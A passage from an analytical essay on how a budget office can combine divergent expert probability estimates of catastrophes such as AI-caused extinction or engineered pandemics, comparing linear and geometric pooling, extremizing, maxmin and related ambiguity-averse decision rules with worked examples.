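In the national example, the experts estimate probabilities of 0.2% and 2%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 1.1%. The corresponding odds are 0.002004 and 0.020408. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.006395, which converts to a probability of 0.64%.

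For the programme example, we treat the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the forecasts in the laboratory trial (0.005%, 0.3% and 1%) as the estimates of three equally weighted experts. The programme breaks even at an annual probability of 0.2%.

| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| National example: pooled risk over ten years | 1.1% | 0.64% |
| National example: best spending, % of GDP a year | 16.9 | 10.9 |
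| Programme example: pooled annual risk | 0.435% | 0.115% |
| Programme example: expected benefit | $435 million | $115 million |
| Programme example: decision at a cost of $200 million | fund | refuse |

In the national example, the two budgets for the United States differ by about $1.8 trillion a year. The published equation appears to mix up its units, so the percentages are useful only for comparing the rules. In the programme example, applying the different rules to the estimates of the same three equally trusted experts leads to opposite decisions.

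Whenever the experts disagree and all their estimates are below 50%, geometric pooling gives a lower probability than linear pooling. The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimate. In the programme example, the 1% estimate accounts for 77% of the total, and any one of the three experts could get the programme funded by giving an estimate above 0.6%, even if the other two said zero.

The geometric pool gives the sceptic much more influence than the linear pool does. If the lowest estimate were 0.0005% instead of 0.005%, the linear pool would barely change, but the geometric pool would fall by more than half, to 0.053%. If the lowest estimate were 0.03%, the geometric pool would be 0.21% and the government would fund the programme. An office should therefore worry about experts who exaggerate a danger if it uses linear pooling, and about experts who dismiss one too quickly if it uses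 geometric pooling.

Choosing a different pooling rule can have the same effect as changing the experts' weights. In the national example, an analyst who kept linear pooling but cut the worried expert's weight from 50% to 24% would get 0.64%, the same result as equal-weight geometric pooling.

### Averaging the budgets instead

A committee might average the spending the experts recommend instead of their probabilities. In the national example, one expert recommends nothing and the other recommends 23.2% of GDP, so the average is 11.6%. The geometric pool happens to give a similar figure, 10.9%, through a quite different calculation.

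In Jones's model, the best budget is zero for any risk below about 0.24%, so the average of the budgets stays the same however far below that threshold the sceptic's estimate is. If that estimate fell from 0.2% to 0.0002%, the average budget would still be 11.6%. The linear pool would fall to 1.0%, which implies a budget of 15.8%, and the geometric pool would fall to 0.02%, which implies no spending.

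If the government thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should choose the budget that does best on average across the two cases. In the model, expected utility is linear in the initial risk, so averaging the results for risks of 0.2% and 2% gives the result for a risk of 1.1%. The best budget is therefore the linear pool's 16.9%. Spending 11.6% instead is a fairly small mistake, since it still achieves about 92% of the gain in expected utility that 16.9% would bring over spending nothing.

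In 1961, the statistician Stone examined when acting on a pooled opinion does at least as well as the average result of acting on each expert's opinion separately. Stone found that it does under special conditions, such as when there are only two experts and their opinions meet a certain restriction, but this is not guaranteed in general.

Averaging decisions doesn't work in the programme example because the programme comes in only one size. Two of the three experts would fund it, but the committee can't fund two-thirds of it. The committee could vote, but a vote would treat the expert who estimates a $300 million benefit the same as the one who estimates $1 billion.

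### What happens when the question is split

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares pooling rules by the requirements each one satisfies. One requirement, *marginalisation*, is that the pooled probability of an event should not depend on whether the analyst also asks about its parts.

Suppose two experts consider the chance of a severe pandemic over some period:

| | Engineered | Natural | No pandemic |
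|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Expert B | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Geometric pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.75% |

Both experts put the total chance of a pandemic at 10%, so the linear pool is also 10%. For the geometric pool, the analyst gives each cause the square root of 1% × 9%, which is 3%, and gives no pandemic 90%. These three figures add up to 96%, so the analyst scales them up to 100%, which makes the chance of a pandemic 6.25%. If the analyst had asked only whether there would be a pandemic, the geometric pool would have been 10%.

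Asking about causes separately therefore cuts the pooled risk by more than a third, although nobody has changed their mind. This matters for a government that funds natural and engineered threats from different budgets, because an official could influence the total risk estimate by choosing how to divide the question.

Linear pooling makes each event's pooled probability depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and it preserves any opinion that all the experts share. Dietrich and List recount a theorem from the early 1980s showing that no other pooling rule has both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes.

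Linear pooling can misstate the probability of a chain of events when it is applied to each step separately. Suppose two experts agree that a catastrophe requires two independent steps. One gives the steps 80% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 80%, so both put the catastrophe at 8%. An analyst who averages the estimates for each step and then multiplies gets 45% × 45%, or about 20%. Geometric pooling of the steps gives 40% × 40%, or 16%, which is also too high. Dietrich and List note that neither rule preserves independence, so events that every expert regards as unrelated can look related after pooling. Analysts can avoid this problem by having each expert multiply their own steps, as Carlsmith did, and pooling only the final probabilities.

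### Pooling before or after new evidence

A pooling method satisfies *external Bayesianity* if, when all the experts receive the same new evidence, the analyst gets the same answer whether she pools their estimates before or after updating on it.

Suppose both experts in the national example see a result that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies each expert's odds by ten. The lower estimate rises from 0.2% to about 2.0%, and the higher one from 2% to about 16.9%.

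| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pooling | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Linear pooling | 10.0% | 9.5% |

In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only rule with this property. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish later described every rule that has it, including some that are not ordinary geometric averages. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that single out geometric pooling technical and not compelling in themselves, but they give a practical reason to want the property. Without it, someone who controls a piece of information could change the group's opinion by choosing when to release it.

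But the mismatch in the linear row comes from keeping the weights fixed. Suppose the new result had a 50% chance of appearing if extinction was coming and a 5% chance if it was not. The worried expert would have given it a 5.9% chance of appearing, and the sceptic 5.1%. Because the worried expert predicted it slightly better, the analyst can raise that expert's weight in proportion, from 50% to 53.7%. Updating the estimates before averaging them then also gives 10.0%. External Bayesianity is therefore a weaker argument for geometric pooling, at least for an office willing to revise its weights.

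### The expert who says zero

If one expert says that a catastrophe is impossible, that expert's odds are zero, so the product of the odds is zero and so is the geometric pool, even if the others think the catastrophe is likely. If another expert says it is certain, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by applying the rule only to experts who give every possibility a probability above zero.

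Sometimes one person's zero should rule out an outcome for the group. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people who start with the same beliefs about two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Together they know that the sequence was heads then tails. Geometric pooling gives that sequence a probability of 100%, because it excludes every outcome that either person has ruled out. Linear pooling gives it only a third, and gives a third each to two heads and two tails, even though one person has ruled out two heads and the other has ruled out two tails.

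An expert who puts the probability of an engineered pandemic at zero has no comparable event to base that on. The zero may be a strong opinion, a rounded answer or the output of a calculation that ignored the chance that it was wrong. Replacing it with a small positive number keeps it from making the whole geometric pool zero, but the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. If the sceptic in the programme example had said zero and the analyst had entered 0.001%, the geometric pool would value the programme at $67 million. With 0.00001%, the value would fall to about $14 million. The linear pool would stay at about $433 million in both cases.

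### Accuracy on questions with known answers

The best-known evidence for geometric pooling comes from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which compared ways of combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median, and an adjusted version did better still.

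A later comparison on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, put the rules in the same order. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pooling | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Linear pooling | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The weights made a bigger difference than the rule. Linear pooling with extra weight on recent forecasts beat geometric pooling with equal weights.

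Part of geometric pooling's lead may also come from Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that things would happen. A rule that lowers small probabilities will score well on such data for that reason alone. Taking the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, instead of the odds, lowers them further. That method is inconsistent, because its probabilities of "yes" and "no" need not add up to 100%, yet it scored 0.114 and beat both geometric and linear pooling. It no longer led when the test was rerun later. On 330 more recent questions, geometric pooling's lead over linear pooling had narrowed, with scores of 0.090 and 0.094 respectively.

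Newer tests use forecasts from AI models. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a continually updated set of forecasting questions, reports a Brier score of 0.194 for geometric pooling of leading models' forecasts and 0.197 for the median. The difference is well within the margin of error of about 0.024.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used later data from the same benchmark to test whether two weaker models together could match the best single model in their group. They tried 1,121 pairs. With equal weights, linear pooling matched or beat the best model in 6.2% of pairs and geometric pooling in 4.6%. Geometric pooling came within 5% of the best model's score in 33% of pairs, and linear pooling in 31%. When they learned the weights from past questions, linear pooling matched or beat the best model in 28% of pairs and geometric pooling in 7.5%.

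The older evidence favours geometric pooling, but the newer evidence favours neither rule until there are enough past results to learn the weights, and nobody has those results for catastrophes.

These tests provide little evidence about catastrophes. When all the estimates are between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually differ by less than three percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the Brier score barely distinguishes one small probability from another. Over 1,000 years like the one in the programme example, the geometric pool implies about one epidemic and the linear pool about four, so a fair test would need a record roughly that long.

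Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the arithmetic mean of several forecasts always has a Brier score at least as good as the average of their separate scores. But the mean may not beat the best forecaster or the geometric pool.

The combined probability also depends on the scoring rule used to judge forecasts. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over picking one expert at random is 30%, the linear pool. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more, it is 25%, the geometric pool. Neither score directly measures which mistakes are expensive for a budget office, so the office has to work that out itself.

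### Extremizing

The adjusted pool that did best in the geopolitical test uses *extremizing*, which moves a pooled forecast further from 50%. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

Averaging forecasts can understate a probability when the forecasters know different things. Dietrich and List imagine a panel whose members all start with a much lower estimate, then each raise it to 90% because of private evidence. Someone who had all their evidence would be more than 90% sure, but averaging their estimates still gives 90%.

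How far to extremize depends on the forecasters. On the geopolitical data of Satopää and colleagues, the best power was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, while 1.5 helped on more recent questions. Metaculus users were underconfident until about 2020 and much less so afterwards, so there was less underconfidence for extremizing to correct. A power that worked on past questions may therefore be too high for new ones.

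For rare catastrophes, extremizing can easily do harm. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 turns the national example's 0.64% into 0.05%, which is below both experts' estimates and so low that the recommended spending under Jones's equation is zero. In the programme example, it turns 0.115% into 0.004%, below all three experts' estimates.

Extremizing goes wrong here because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so it counts every estimate below 50% as evidence against the event. Suppose three experts all started with an estimate of 0.01% for an epidemic, and each raised it to 0.3% after seeing different evidence. The combined estimate should be above 0.3%, because each expert has separate evidence that an epidemic is more likely, but extremizing would lower it below 0.3%.

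### Why expected value favours the linear pool

Forecasters disagree about which rule should be the default. Those who prefer geometric pooling cite the accuracy tests and external Bayesianity, and they add that linear pooling wastes information from very low estimates. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the linear pool is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the second expert says 0.01% instead. The geometric pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, so it reflects the second expert's greater confidence.

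*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against geometric pooling. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the analyst has no idea which to trust, geometric pooling gives about 3.2%. The post calls this a bad answer and recommends the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. If the analyst knows that the more sceptical expert is better informed, it makes sense to give that expert more weight.

The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when the probability is going into an expected-value calculation. Suppose exactly one of the three experts in the programme example has the right model of the danger, and each is equally likely to be that expert. The programme is then worth $5 million, $300 million or $1 billion, with a one-third chance of each:

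(1/3 × $5 million) + (1/3 × $300 million) + (1/3 × $1,000 million) = $435 million

Averaging the benefits gives the same result as multiplying $100 billion by the linear pool of 0.435%, because the expected benefit is proportional to the probability. Under this assumption, the geometric pool's $115 million understates the expected benefit. A government that relied on it would turn down some programmes whose expected benefit is more than twice their cost.

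If the sceptic's estimate is zero, the geometric pool is also zero. The programme then has no estimated value, even if the possible loss is $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and despite a one-in-three chance that the expert who says 1% is right.

Supporters of geometric pooling have accepted much of this. They recommend the arithmetic mean when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and geometric pooling when each expert has already considered everyone's arguments and given an overall view. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. They find a similar condition for the arithmetic mean, which is exact when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which.

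Geometric pooling is exact in other situations, such as when two forecasters have independent evidence and both exaggerate it by doubling the logarithm of their odds. It is also exact when both use the same evidence, but if they interpret it identically, they will give the same number and any average of their estimates will equal it.

Dietrich and List are more critical of linear pooling, which they regard as a fair way to represent a group's opinions but not a good way to use its evidence. That seems too strong for this kind of decision. When one of several models is correct but the agency doesn't know which, it has a good epistemic reason to average their estimates. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) also derives the linear pool from Bayes' theorem, for a decision-maker who has specified only what estimates to expect from the experts on average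 and who wants a consistent formula.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI extinction risk, the two sides still differed by a factor of more than 150 after eight weeks of discussion. That looks more like a disagreement between rival models of the world than like two noisy readings of the same evidence. The linear pool is therefore probably the better default for a budget based on expected value. The experts don't fit the rival-models description perfectly, because each had presumably made some allowance for being wrong, and because all of them may be wrong. The linear pool is also only as good as the weights assigned to the models, which are a matter of judgement.

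### When the linear pool gives the wrong answer

The benefit has to be proportional to the probability being averaged, and this can fail when a decision covers many years. Suppose the three experts in the programme example each believe in a constant annual risk. Their estimates of at least one epidemic over a century are 0.5%, 26% and 63%, which average 30%. Averaging their annual risks first, to 0.435%, and then compounding over a century would give 35%. If one of the experts is right, the correct figure is 30%, because each decade without an epidemic would make the most worried expert's model less likely, and compounding a fixed average ignores this. The analyst should convert each estimate to the period of the decision before averaging.

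Averaging also fails when experts hold separate pieces of evidence about the same event. Suppose two officials both start from a 0.2% chance of an attack next year. One learns that a hostile group has recruited a virologist, and the other learns of a suspicious order for laboratory equipment. Each raises the estimate to 2% without knowing what the other has learned. Linear and geometric pooling both give 2%, even though the two discoveries together should raise the estimate further.

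Tammet and colleagues give the right formula for this case, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the attack is coming. The analyst multiplies the officials' odds and divides by the odds they both started from:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂)/*o*₀

The answer is about 17%, more than eight times either official's estimate. In the national example, the formula's result depends heavily on the probability the experts started with. If both started at 0.2%, only the worried expert has learned anything, and the combined estimate is 2%. If both started at 2%, only the other expert has learned anything, and the combined estimate is 0.2%. The analyst can't tell from the two estimates alone which result is correct.

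However, multiplying odds counts any shared evidence twice. AI experts have mostly read the same papers and heard each other's arguments, so the formula is unlikely to suit their estimates. It fits biosecurity better, where some officials see classified reports that others do not. Even there, the simplest solution is to show one group the evidence and ask for a new estimate.

Estimates based on separate evidence should sometimes be averaged rather than multiplied. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who watch different tosses of the same coin. If both have seen the same large number of tosses, the average of their predictions for the next toss is close to what someone who had seen all the tosses would predict. The same applies to accident records. If one expert has found 2 failures in 1,000 similar systems and another has found 20 in a different 1,000, together they have found 22 in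 2,000. That is 1.1%, exactly the linear pool of 0.2% and 2%. This case differs from that of the officials because these experts have samples of a general rate rather than clues about one particular attack.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also examine what happens when the two people each give a probability for every possible rate of heads. Suppose one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 in a different 100. Averaging their probabilities arithmetically produces two humps, one near 70% and one near 30%, although their combined tosses are good evidence that the rate is near 50%. Geometric pooling produces a single peak at 50%, but the result is less certain than it should be because it reflects 50 heads in 100 tosses instead of 100 in 200. An analyst who collects whole ranges of possible risk from experts with separate data may have good reason to pool them geometrically, even if a linear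 pool would be right for the experts' single best estimates.

A further problem arises when the programme's effectiveness depends on which expert is right. So far, the programme has removed 10% of the risk in every case. But an expert might put the annual risk at 1% precisely because engineered pathogens would be easy to make and hard to stop. Suppose that, if this expert is right, the programme would remove only 1% of the risk:

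| Annual risk if this expert is right | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 10% | $5 million |
| 0.3% | 10% | $300 million |
| 1% | 1% | $100 million |
| Average benefit | | $135 million |

The programme's expected benefit of $135 million is less than its $200 million cost. An analyst who pooled the probabilities and the effectiveness estimates separately would multiply a 0.435% probability by an average risk reduction of 7% and a $1 trillion loss, get about $305 million, and fund the programme. That figure is too high because it combines a probability that comes mostly from one expert with an effectiveness that comes mostly from the other two. The analyst should instead ask each expert how much the programme would achieve if that expert's own view of the danger were correct, calculate the benefit under each view, and average the results.

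## Planning for the least favourable probability

An agency that doesn't want to weight the experts can keep the whole range of estimates and ask how badly each option could turn out across that range.

### The rule and its axioms

Under maxmin expected utility, the agency first lists the probabilities it considers possible, which form a set *C*. It calculates an option's expected utility under every probability in the set and scores the option by the lowest result. It then chooses the option with the highest score. The score of an option *f* is

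*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

where E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] is the expected utility of *f* if *p* is the true probability. When *C* contains only one probability, this is ordinary expected utility.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) identifies the preferences that lead to this rule. Expected utility requires *independence*, which means that if you prefer *f* to *g*, you must still prefer *f* when a coin toss might replace either of them with a third option *h*. The paper requires this only when *h* gives the same result whatever happens, a weaker condition called *certainty-independence*. It adds *uncertainty aversion*, which means that a coin toss between two equally good options must be at least as good as either.

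The weaker condition allows hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, where 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. If a coin toss decides which of the two colours to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3, however many balls are black. Maxmin therefore ranks the coin toss above both bets. Full independence would rule out this ranking, because someone indifferent between black and yellow would also have to be indifferent between either bet and the toss.

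The rule also produces the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, a bet on red scores 1/3 and a bet on black scores 0. A bet on black or yellow scores 2/3, while one on red or yellow scores 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.

### Applying the rule to the two examples

In the national example, a higher risk of extinction makes the expected outcome worse at every level of spending. The least favourable estimate is therefore always 2%, and the rule recommends the worried expert's budget of 23.2% of GDP a year. The sceptic's estimate has no effect, whether 0.2% or one in a billion. If the sceptic's 0.2% is correct, the lost consumption is worth about three times as much as the extra safety.

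In the programme example, the least favourable of the three estimates is 1% a year. At that risk, the expected loss is $10 billion without the programme, and $9 billion plus the programme's $200 million cost with it. The agency therefore funds the programme, and would do so whenever the highest estimate was above the break-even probability of 0.2%.

A budget office could easily get this calculation wrong, because analysts usually work out a programme's net benefit and count refusal as zero. On that basis, the programme loses $195 million if the 0.005% expert is right and gains $800 million if the 1% expert is right. Its lowest net benefit is below zero, so the agency would refuse it.

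In ordinary expected utility, subtracting the same baseline from every option never changes the ranking. Under maxmin, this is safe only if the baseline has the same expected value under every probability, which is the case certainty-independence covers. If the baseline is refusing the programme, its expected cost ranges from $50 million to $10 billion depending on which probability is right, so the agency has to compare total losses rather than savings relative to refusal.

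### When caution means spending less

Maxmin has a reputation for recommending heavy spending, but the least favourable case can also be one in which spending does no good. In Jones's model, money can remove at most a fraction φ of the extinction risk, and the baseline sets φ at one half. The recommendation changes if the agency is also unsure about φ:

| What the agency considers possible | Least favourable case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
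|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.2% or 2%; φ is 0.5 | 2% risk, φ of 0.5 | 23.2 |
| Risk of 0.2% or 2%; φ is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 | 2% risk, φ of 0.2 | 13.4 |
| Risk of 0.2% or 2%; φ is anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | 2% risk, φ of 0 | 0 |

If φ might be zero, then in the worst case the country faces a 2% risk whatever it does, and spending only makes it poorer. Recommended spending is zero once the lowest φ is below about 0.06. Even the figure in the middle row is less than the 16.9% that linear pooling gives when φ is one half. An agency that is cautious about both the risk and how well spending reduces it can therefore end up spending less than one that averages the risks.

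The budget depends on which expert doubts that spending works. If only the 0.2% expert thinks spending is useless, the least favourable case is still a 2% risk that money can reduce, and the budget stays at 23.2%. The budget falls to zero only if the agency considers it possible that the risk is 2% and spending cannot reduce it.

Jones drew φ uniformly from between 0 and 1 in the simulations that gave an average budget of 8.1% of GDP. Applying maxmin to the full range of those simulations, including the endpoint of zero, would give no budget.

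Spending can also create new dangers. Suppose the 1% expert in the programme example thinks the programme's laboratories would have a 0.1% chance each year of releasing a pathogen that caused another $1 trillion epidemic. That adds $1 billion to the expected loss with the programme, bringing it to $10.2 billion, against $10 billion without it, so an agency planning for the least favourable case would now refuse the programme.

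Delaying AI raises the same problem. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on the possibility that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face large risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. Faster growth might then be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 2% if AI goes ahead and nearly zero if governments delay it, while another puts it at 0.2% without a delay and 3% with one. The worst case is 2% for going ahead and 3% for delaying, so an agency using maxmin would go ahead. With only the first expert's estimates, it would delay.

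### Milder rules

The *α-maxmin* rule scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities, with weight α on the lowest and 1 − α on the highest. When α is 1, the rule is ordinary maxmin, and when α is 0, the agency plans for the best case. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) traces the idea to work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951 and by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow in 1972.

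In the national example, the worst case is always 2% and the best is always 0.2%. Expected utility is linear in the risk, so weighting the two cases gives the same answer as using a single risk of α × 2% + (1 − α) × 0.2%:

| α | Equivalent risk over ten years | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.65% | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 16.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.55% | 20.5 |
| 1 | 2% | 23.2 |

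This gives the same budget as linear pooling with a weight of α on the worried expert, but for a different reason. An agency that sets α at 0.75 has no view on which expert is right and dislikes not knowing, whereas an agency that gives the worried expert a pooling weight of 75% thinks that expert is probably right.

With more than two experts, α-maxmin uses only the lowest and highest estimates. In the programme example, it takes a weighted average of 0.005% and 1% and leaves out the 0.3%. The agency funds the programme if α is above about 0.2.

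The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a different compromise in 2005, the *smooth model*. The analyst calculates the expected utility of an option under each expert's probability, puts each result through a curve *g*, and takes a weighted average:

*V*(*f*) = *w*₁*g*(E₁[*u*(*f*)]) + *w*₂*g*(E₂[*u*(*f*)]) + … + *w*ₙ*g*(Eₙ[*u*(*f*)])

If *g* is a straight line, the rule is linear pooling. If *g* flattens as utility rises, an improvement counts for more when an expert who expects a bad outcome is right. The more sharply *g* bends, the closer the rule comes to maxmin.

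With equal weights in the national example, any such curve gives a budget between 16.9% (linear pooling) and 23.2% (maxmin). If the curve makes a small improvement count four times as much in the worried expert's case as in the sceptic's, the worried expert has 80% of the effective weight and the budget is about 21%.

For the programme example, one simple version squares each expert's expected loss and then chooses the option with the lowest average. The table shows the highest annual cost at which each rule would still fund the programme:

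| Rule | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| Geometric pooling | $115 million |
| Linear pooling | $435 million |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | $503 million |
| Smooth model, squared losses | $800 million |
| Maxmin | $1 billion |

At the actual cost of $200 million, every rule except geometric pooling funds the programme.

The smooth model uses everyone's estimate, but it needs weights as well as a curve. An agency that turned to maxmin because it couldn't weigh its experts would face the same problem again. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose α-maxmin over the smooth model partly because there seems to be no standard way to set the weights when the range of possibilities differs between options.

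### Who chooses the set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem starts with a person's preferences and derives the set of probabilities from them. But a budget office needs the set before it can know what it prefers, so whoever draws up the set may in effect be choosing the budget.

Including every expert's estimate in the set, the obvious choice, lets a single expert determine the recommended budget. Suppose 99 experts put the ten-year risk in Jones's model at 0.2% and one puts it at 10%. Geometric pooling gives a budget of zero, linear pooling gives 2.6% of GDP, and maxmin gives 39.5%. Maxmin would give the same budget if 99 experts put the risk at 10% and one put it at 0.2%.

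*Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) uses a similar example, with nine experts at 40% and one at 10%, to argue that keeping every estimate may be too extreme. It proposes that the agency instead choose a set of possible weightings of the experts and score each option by its lowest weighted average across that set. The rule is linear pooling if the set contains only one weighting, and full maxmin if it contains every possible weighting, including 100% for one expert.

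With the 100 experts above, the agency might cap each expert's weight at 5%. The least favourable weights then put 5% on the expert who says 10%, which makes the risk 0.69% and the budget 11.8% of GDP. This budget is still more than four times the one under linear pooling, so the lone expert has a lot of influence but no longer determines the budget alone.

Experts who are unsure of a probability can give a range. Crès and colleagues prove that the agency gets the same answer whether it combines the experts' ranges or asks each expert for a worst-case valuation of each option and combines those. The second method is much easier in practice, because an expert can report one number per option instead of a full set of probabilities.

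They also warn against keeping only the probabilities that everyone accepts. If one expert thinks an event has at least a 50% chance and another thinks it has at most a 50% chance, the only probability they both accept is 50%. The agency would end up with an exact probability even though neither expert was sure of one.

The case for this rule rests on unanimity. If every expert thinks one option is at least as good as another, the agency should agree. In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2018) considers methods in which the agency's valuation of an option depends only on the experts' valuations of it, and shows that a set of weights is the only such method that always meets this condition. In 2009, the economists Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud derived a rule of the same form from different assumptions.

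None of this determines whether the agency's limit should be 5% or 50%. The limit reflects both how reliable the agency thinks the experts are and how much it dislikes ambiguity, and nobody could separate the two from the final budget alone. The agency can at least set the limit before it sees the estimates, so that nobody can choose it to get a particular budget.

### A test on climate policy

Climate economists have several respectable estimates of how much the planet will warm, and no agreed way to choose between them. *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010) applied the smooth model to this problem and found that a stronger dislike of ambiguity could justify cutting emissions either more or less, depending on the details of the model.

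In *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) added scientific ambiguity to DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy. They found that the value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion, and in some plausible cases the increase was very large. In those cases, ambiguity aversion had an effect on welfare comparable to that of other parameters that economists have studied much more.

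Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the value of a programme against AI or biological risks. It gives more weight to the experts who expect the worst, so it raises the value of a programme that would do the most good if they are right. The programme in the original example is of this kind, because its benefit rises in proportion to the risk. But if the programme would remove only 1% of the risk when the 1% expert is right, its value is $100 million under maxmin, less than the $135 million under linear pooling.

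The size of the climate result doesn't carry over, because climate scientists can at least base their competing estimates on physics and temperature records.

### Plans that change when evidence arrives

Maxmin can lead an agency to make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose an epidemic is coming from one of three strains of a virus. Strain A has a 1/3 chance of being the cause, and strains B and C share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. The agency already has a vaccine against C and can afford one more. These are its chances of having the right vaccine:

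| Vaccine ordered | Before any test | After a test rules out C |
|---|---|---|
| A | between 1/3 and 1 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| B | exactly 2/3 | between 0 and 2/3 |

Before the test, a planner using maxmin prefers B. If the test rules out C, the planner prefers A. Someone who assigns a single probability to each outcome could never switch like this. They would prefer B at the start only if they thought B more likely than A, and ruling out C doesn't change which of the two is more likely.

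Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use bets with this structure to argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational. An agency that doesn't foresee the switch might plan to buy B, pay a fee to delay its order until after the test, and then buy A instead. If the test had found C, its existing vaccine would have worked anyway. In every case it would have done better to order A at the start and save the fee.

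An agency that does foresee the switch might, oddly for a health agency, refuse to look at a free test result so that it can't be tempted away from B.

The agency could also force itself to keep to its plan. But an agency that had never bought the C vaccine would have planned to order A, since A alone has a 1/3 chance of being right and B alone might have none. The agency's order would therefore depend on whether it had once bought a vaccine that became useless when the test ruled out C. That purchase is a sunk cost, which economists teach their students to ignore.

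Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these are trade-offs and not mistakes. People would like their theory of choice to allow any attitude to ambiguity, to ignore possibilities that are now closed, and to make them carry out their original plans. They can have any two of these in full, but not all three. On this view, the agency refuses the test because staying ignorant is its only way to commit to ordering B. If it could bind itself some other way, it would be happy to see the result.

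The most popular solution in applied work, from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, restricts the sets of probabilities an agency may use. In the vaccine case, the agency would work backwards from what it would think after the test. Ordering B then scores zero from the start, because C might have had no chance to begin with, and B might have no chance once the test has ruled out C. Ordering A scores 1/3, so the agency orders A and never changes its mind. But it has had to ignore its knowledge that B and C together have a 2/3 chance.

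I would not reject maxmin on these grounds for a decision like the programme example, where the 1% expert's estimate is the least favourable for both options. If the experts agree on how to interpret new evidence, that expert's estimate will still be the least favourable afterwards. The agency then makes the same choices as someone who believes the 1% expert, so it has no reason to reverse its plan. Reversals become possible when the options have different worst cases, as with the vaccines or a programme whose laboratories might leak.

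### Whether a government should dislike ambiguity for its citizens

Governments already use their citizens' attitudes to risk when they set the value of a statistical life, so they could reasonably consider any dislike of ambiguity too. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* (Heal and Millner, 2015) describes climate change as an "out-of-sample" problem, in which past observations do little to narrow down what will happen. That is at least as true of extinction caused by AI.

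Whether citizens' dislike of ambiguity deserves this respect depends partly on where it comes from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown odds are misapplying a sensible habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet with odds you can't check may have rigged it. If most people would change their choices once they understood this, a government shouldn't copy the mistake. Siniscalchi replies that some people will still dislike ambiguity after thinking it over, and that no principle of rationality requires them to be embarrassed.

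Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation also gives agencies a reason to plan for the worst case against terrorists, who can study a country's defences and choose a pathogen those defences don't cover. It gives no such reason for pessimism about natural pandemics, because no opponent chooses the virus or its timing.

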